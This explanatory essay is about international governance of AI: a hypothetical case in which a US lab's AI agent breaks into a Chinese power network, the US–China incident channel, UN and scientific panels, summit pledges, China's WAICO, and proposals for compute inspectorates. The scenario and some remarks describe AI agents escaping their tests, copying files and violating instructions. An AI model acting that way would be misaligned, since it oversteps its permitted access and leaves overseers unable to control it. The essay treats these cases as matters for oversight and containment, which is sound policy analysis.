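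The American duty officer doesn't know either. The firm that owns the servers can identify its customer, but its lawyers may want a formal demand first. Once officials reach Corvane, its engineers compare the addresses with their test records, stop the agent and check for copies. The State Department, the intelligence agencies and Corvane's lawyers then want to read the reply before it goes out.

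Nobody can fully prove that this was not a state attack. American intelligence agencies can deny involvement, but Beijing would expect them to do so even if the attack were real. Corvane's records would help, but Beijing might distrust them because, as Asia Society notes, it increasingly sees American AI laboratories as part of the national security state. Giving up the access would be the best evidence. If Corvane names both accounts and explains how its agent got in, the power company can lock it out. A government preparing an attack would be reluctant to give up its way in, though it might have others.

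Corvane can also say which files its agent copied without handing over the model or revealing its training methods. The hardest thing to disclose is the weakness the agent used. The power company needs to know about it to fix it, but American spies may be using it elsewhere and want to keep it secret.

Even if all goes well, Beijing waits 15 hours for a full answer while its analysts wonder whether the United States is preparing for a war over Taiwan. The duty officer should therefore reply within an hour to say that the government is investigating. He should not deny that the agent is American until he knows it isn't, because a false denial would ruin Beijing's trust in the next message.

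The channel mainly shortens the time it takes to send a question and approve an answer. In the bad case, 30 of the 43 days pass before anyone notices the intruder, and no hotline can shorten that delay. The response would be quickest if Corvane caught its own agent and told Washington, which could warn Beijing before the power company noticed anything. No federal law requires Corvane to do so. If a Chinese company's agent entered an American network instead, Beijing could more easily compel the company to answer, but Washington might doubt that the company had acted alone.

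### Would anyone send a warning, and would anyone believe it?

A warning can embarrass the sender by revealing that one of its laboratories has lost control of an agent, and it can also reveal to a rival how capable the agent is. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Limiting messages to what the recipient needs to contain the damage would help, but a government would still be tempted to stay silent if the victim hadn't noticed the incident.

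Staying silent about an incident is also risky. When the Chernobyl nuclear reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation and Moscow had to admit the accident, but its silence had already damaged its credibility. This argument is weaker for AI because computer intrusions are easier to hide than radiation, though the victim may still find the evidence later.

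Sceptics can also object that a government could attack on purpose and call it an accident. But the recipient can keep its defences up while it checks the details, and it can give more weight to an explanation if the sender also gives up something valuable, such as the access it gained. Suppose Chinese analysts initially see an even chance that the Fujian break-in was an attack. If a government would give up its access nine times in ten after a real accident, but only three times in ten after an attack, seeing it do so should lower the analysts' estimate of the chance of an attack to 25%. That is still too high to ignore, but the drop is a good reason to investigate before retaliating.

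A harder problem is that private companies hold most of the facts. Triolo thinks both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Karson and Koh agree that better reporting at home would help, but argue that waiting for it could take too long. Their case for starting now is stronger, because the victim's government can use the channel to ask a question even if no company has reported anything. But until companies have to report, governments will struggle to warn each other before the victim notices.

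A channel could also become an excuse to neglect prevention. A president who can point to a hotline may feel less pressure to make companies secure their tests, which would be more expensive and less popular with the industry. The Lawfare article accepts that many safety measures should focus on prevention, and presents a hotline as an addition to them. A channel could also help with prevention if officials reviewed each incident together afterwards, one of the four functions Godek and Elmgren propose for their dialogue.

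As well as providing for warnings, the 1971 agreement required each country to maintain and improve its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing could add a similar promise about AI agents to the channel's rules. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, might object. Stan reports that Kratsios wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But the 1971 agreement let each government decide which improvements were necessary, so a similar promise on AI would not put either country's companies under foreign control.

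## Which international institutions could help governments catch up?

International bodies can already give governments shared evidence about AI risk and, to a lesser extent, shared tests. Leaders also have plenty of forums for discussing it. But no international body can check what a company is training or make it stop, and neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to admit inspectors.

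| Body | Work | Speed | Access to models | Authority over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Evidence | Yearly, with short updates | None of its own | None |
| UN scientific panel | Evidence | First report in three months, then yearly | None of its own | None |
| Network of AI institutes | Testing | Three joint exercises by July 2025 | Whatever its members can obtain | None |
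| AI summits | Political agreement | Every 6 to 12 months | None | Voluntary pledges |
| UN Global Dialogue | Political agreement | Yearly | None | None |
| G7 | Political agreement | Five months to agree a code in 2023 | None | Voluntary reports |
| G20 | Political agreement | Yearly summits | None | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Training and joint projects | A year from proposal to signature | None announced | None announced |
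| An AI inspectorate (proposed) | Verification and enforcement | Probably years | Records from chips and data centres | Through member states |

### Two scientific reports

Governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 asked for a scientific review of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and Britain's AISI provides the secretariat. Participating governments nominate advisers, who comment on drafts but cannot veto findings. An interim edition, the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, came out before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

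If time horizons double every four months, they double three times between editions of a yearly report, which makes the report hard to keep current. Bengio's team published two short updates in the autumn of 2025 to reduce the delay.

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates through an independent review, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They serve three-year terms and do not represent their governments, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting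 against.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its first report in three months and published it on 1 July 2026. The panel concluded that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and found that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems. It can also publish briefs between its annual reports. The subjects it has suggested so far include child safety, the environment and financial markets. AI agents are not on the list, though it is open-ended.

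Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and the panel cites his Safety Report, so the same warning in both reports does not count as two independent opinions. The UN panel's advantage is its membership, because a minister in Senegal or Chile may take a warning more seriously from a panel that includes a scientist from her own country.

There is stronger evidence that governments receive these reports than that they act on them. The UN sent the panel's findings to all 193 member states, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). A minister changing a bill or a budget because of a finding would be better evidence of influence. Bengio also led one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice, so some of the same expertise has reached European regulators. But the United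 States, which backed the first edition of the Safety Report, withheld its support from the new one, TIME reported in February 2026.

Governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard for them to disown. No government has to approve the AI reports, so they come out faster but are easier to ignore.

Neither group of scientists can demand to see a model or a company's records. The UN panel warned that AI agents were already violating instructions, but it had no way of learning that OpenAI had seen its models reach the open internet a few weeks earlier.

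### Testing together

The AI security institutes formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

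Its members carried out three joint exercises in their first year. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers assessed Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. The second, published in early 2025, compared how well two models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

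These exercises mainly taught the institutes how to test models. Two teams can give the same model the same task and get different results because one allows more attempts, or because a translated question is harder than the original. Solving such problems helps officials in Tokyo interpret a warning from London the way it was meant. It also helps countries without an institute, which could use the shared tests on a model their hospitals plan to buy.

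The exercises did less to warn governments about new dangers, because the first two tested models that anyone could already download rather than the most capable systems before release. The British and American institutes showed in late 2024 that pre-release testing was possible when they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But each institute depends on its own arrangements with companies for access, and the network cannot replace access that a member loses. Britain's role as coordinator gave it no right to object when the US government asked American developers to hold back new models.

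### What the AI summits promised

The summits have produced several useful promises, most of them at the first two meetings.

| Summit | Main promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A shared scientific report; companies to let governments test models before release | The report exists. Testing remains voluntary and some institutes have lost access |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A network of institutes; 16 companies to publish safety frameworks before the next summit | The network exists. Most of the companies published, some of them late |
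| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Too vague to check. Britain and the United States did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Companies to share anonymous data on how people use AI and to improve tests in more languages | Unclear |

At the Bletchley summit, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Later hosts gave more attention to investment, jobs and access. More governments attended, which made the meetings more representative, but dozens of governments are unlikely to agree on a text that requires much of any of them.

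The Seoul promise is the most relevant to loss of control. Each company agreed to define a limit beyond which it would consider risks intolerable and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that limit. But each company sets its own limit and decides whether a model has reached it. The summits have no permanent staff who could check, so a company that breaks its promise risks only bad publicity.

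### The UN Dialogue, the G7 and the G20

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every government had an equal seat, which is rare in discussions of AI. Participants called for a move from abstract ethics to practical measures, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). However, the meeting created no duties for companies or states. The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform a second session in New York in May 2027, according to the UN's page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

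Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). A smaller UN group, the AI for Good Global Commission, is meant to widen access to AI and build trust. Its more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Critics object that it has no members from civil society or universities, who may notice harms sooner than ministers or companies do.

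The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, is small enough to move faster. Its leaders began work on generative AI in Hiroshima in May 2023 and had agreed a code of conduct for developers by October. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, later invited companies to report on how they follow the code, and about 20 had published answers by April 2025. The reports make it easier to compare companies' practices, but nobody audits them. China, which has some of the leading developers, is also not in the G7.

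The G20 cannot compel a government or a company to do anything, but it includes both the United States and China and has created useful bodies before, so it might seem a better place to build something new. After the 2008 financial crisis, its leaders set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. According to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026), the board's chair told G20 finance ministers around the start of September 2026 that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

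That same week, a White House official said the United States would press the other members, at a two-day meeting in North Carolina, not to create any new bodies to oversee AI. Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were due to attend in person and Elon Musk by video. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

The United States hosts the G20 in 2026 and so also controls much of its agenda. It has cut the number of working groups from 16 to four, and AI falls under the one on innovation, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026). The leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. If their declaration mentions AI, its wording on oversight will show how far the other members have accepted the American position.

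### Why Washington opposes global rules

Trump repeated his objection at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

There is a reasonable case for his position. American companies would bear much of the cost of global rules, while most of the governments voting on them would have no frontier developers to regulate. American courts and a free press would probably expose any American violations, but the United States could not be sure that China would obey the same rules. A new organisation with a poor mandate might survive for decades, because its staff and members would have reasons to keep it.

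But these arguments against giving an international body power over companies are much weaker against a body that compares test results or passes on warnings, because national governments would still make every decision. The Trump administration has accepted that kind of cooperation with China by agreeing to the incident channel, so it would be hard to argue that telling other countries about the same incidents threatens American sovereignty.

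### China's new organisation

China proposed its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They included Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

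The number of founding members had grown to 38 by November, when China became the first to ratify it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reports that the agreement took legal effect on 26 November, but that may only be the date of Russia's own decree.

WAICO, based in Shanghai, aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The work described so far consists of sharing technology, aligning national strategies and running joint research and education projects. China has not announced any plan for WAICO to test frontier models, investigate incidents or inspect developers.

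Xi promised at the launch that China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. That averages fewer than ten places a year for each of more than 100 countries. Even so, ten trained officials could make a real difference to a ministry that has none.

Beijing says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, yet WAICO is a separate organisation headquartered in China. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His support makes it harder to dismiss WAICO as a rival to the UN. But the United States is not a member, so WAICO has no influence over most of the leading developers. Its influence over Chinese developers depends on whether Beijing will let a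 body it founded criticise them.

### What states without frontier companies want

The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the UN panel. All other countries share the remaining 10%. Most governments therefore depend on AI models they cannot build or inspect.

Many of these governments are more concerned about access than about loss of control. Organisations and individuals sent the UN more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva Dialogue. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and expertise) first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to EIN Presswire. India is expected to argue in Miami that developing countries need access to computing power and models, according to NDTV Profit. At the Geneva Dialogue, the Emirati AI minister, Omar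 Sultan Al Olama, called for governing AI's effects rather than the technology itself, according to WAM's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates* (2026).

Britain, Australia and other countries have asked for global safety standards, so opinion among these states is divided. This division helps explain why WAICO could attract members quickly. It offers training and technology to governments that want them and asks little in return. A body that inspected data centres would find it much harder to recruit members, because the countries most willing to join would have very little to inspect.

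### How would an inspectorate work?

In 2023, Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would inspect governments instead of companies. It would set minimum standards for regulating AI and certify each country that met them. This resembles civil aviation, where a UN agency audits countries' safety authorities, which in turn supervise the airlines.

Members would enforce the scheme through trade. They would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and could stop selling it advanced chips. If Arden, the invented country, let a company train a dangerous model without supervision, it could lose its export markets within months. The threat would be much less believable against the United States or China, since few countries could afford to stop trading with either. The scheme would probably work only if both joined voluntarily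 and then helped to impose it on others.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, published a far stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Owners of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, would have to register it and let it be monitored. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, by disabling the hardware.

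The two thresholds complement each other. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second, and perhaps 40% of that during training. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations needs about 29,000 chip-days, which is five years on 16 chips or three days on 10,000. Inspectors could therefore ignore small groups of chips and concentrate on large ones, which are also easier to find because they use so much electricity.

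The inspectors would still need to know what the large data centres were doing. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, described one method in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the training data and settings. Inspectors would pick a few snapshots, repeat a small part of the training, and check that the result matched. They could do this without taking the model off the developer's premises. The method depends on tracking the chips from the factory, since a developer could otherwise train models secretly on untracked chips.

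MIRI's proposal would stop companies from training new models at today's frontier, which Trump has explicitly refused to do. Trager's is more compatible with continued development, but it would take effect slowly, because governments would first have to agree on standards and pass laws to meet them. Both proposals focus on the creation of models, so they would do less about an agent that a company has already trained and is testing carelessly, as in the Hugging Face attack, unless the rules also covered testing.

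### The comparison with nuclear inspectors

People who want an AI inspectorate often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its inspectors visit nuclear plants, count material, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has diverted it to make weapons. The comparison works best for advanced computer chips, which, like enriched uranium, are physical, scarce and difficult to make. Only a few companies can produce them. The IAEA has also shown that inspectors can check sensitive sites without learning all their secrets, and that rivals can build such a system together, since the United States and the Soviet Union both helped create the agency during the Cold War.

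The comparison with nuclear material is much weaker for trained models. Plutonium has to be physically moved, whereas a thief can copy a model in hours, and anyone can run an open-weight model without asking its maker. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and that number has stayed useful for decades. But if developers halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today will take 10^24 in just over three years. An AI inspectorate would then have to keep lowering its threshold, bringing more data centres and ordinary businesses under inspection each time.

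The two agencies would also inspect different kinds of country. The IAEA's strictest routine inspections apply to states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open to inspection. An AI inspectorate with the same exemption would leave out the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers are based.

Enforcement has the same weakness. The IAEA cannot punish states. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later, despite pressure from nearly every other government. An AI agency that relied on the Council could not impose sanctions on the United States or China, the two countries that matter most, though a public finding might still embarrass a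 government or frighten a company's investors.

### A warning system for other countries

A duty to warn would be much easier to agree on than inspections. The US–China channel covers only two countries. No international office existed to alert Australia to the Medicare breach. The OECD tracks AI incidents mainly through news reports, so it tends to learn about an incident when the public does.

The nuclear precedent is more encouraging. Five months after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments meeting at the IAEA adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross its borders. It came into force the following month. Governments could move that fast partly because the IAEA already existed and had technical staff and a place to negotiate.

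A similar AI convention could require each government to promptly tell any affected country when a company on the government's territory learns that one of the company's agents has entered computers in that country. The network of institutes could handle the messages, although the network would need China's cooperation and staff on duty at all hours. The convention would not limit what companies may build, so it would avoid Trump's main objection to global rules. But, like the US–China channel, it would work reliably only if companies had to report incidents to their own governments.
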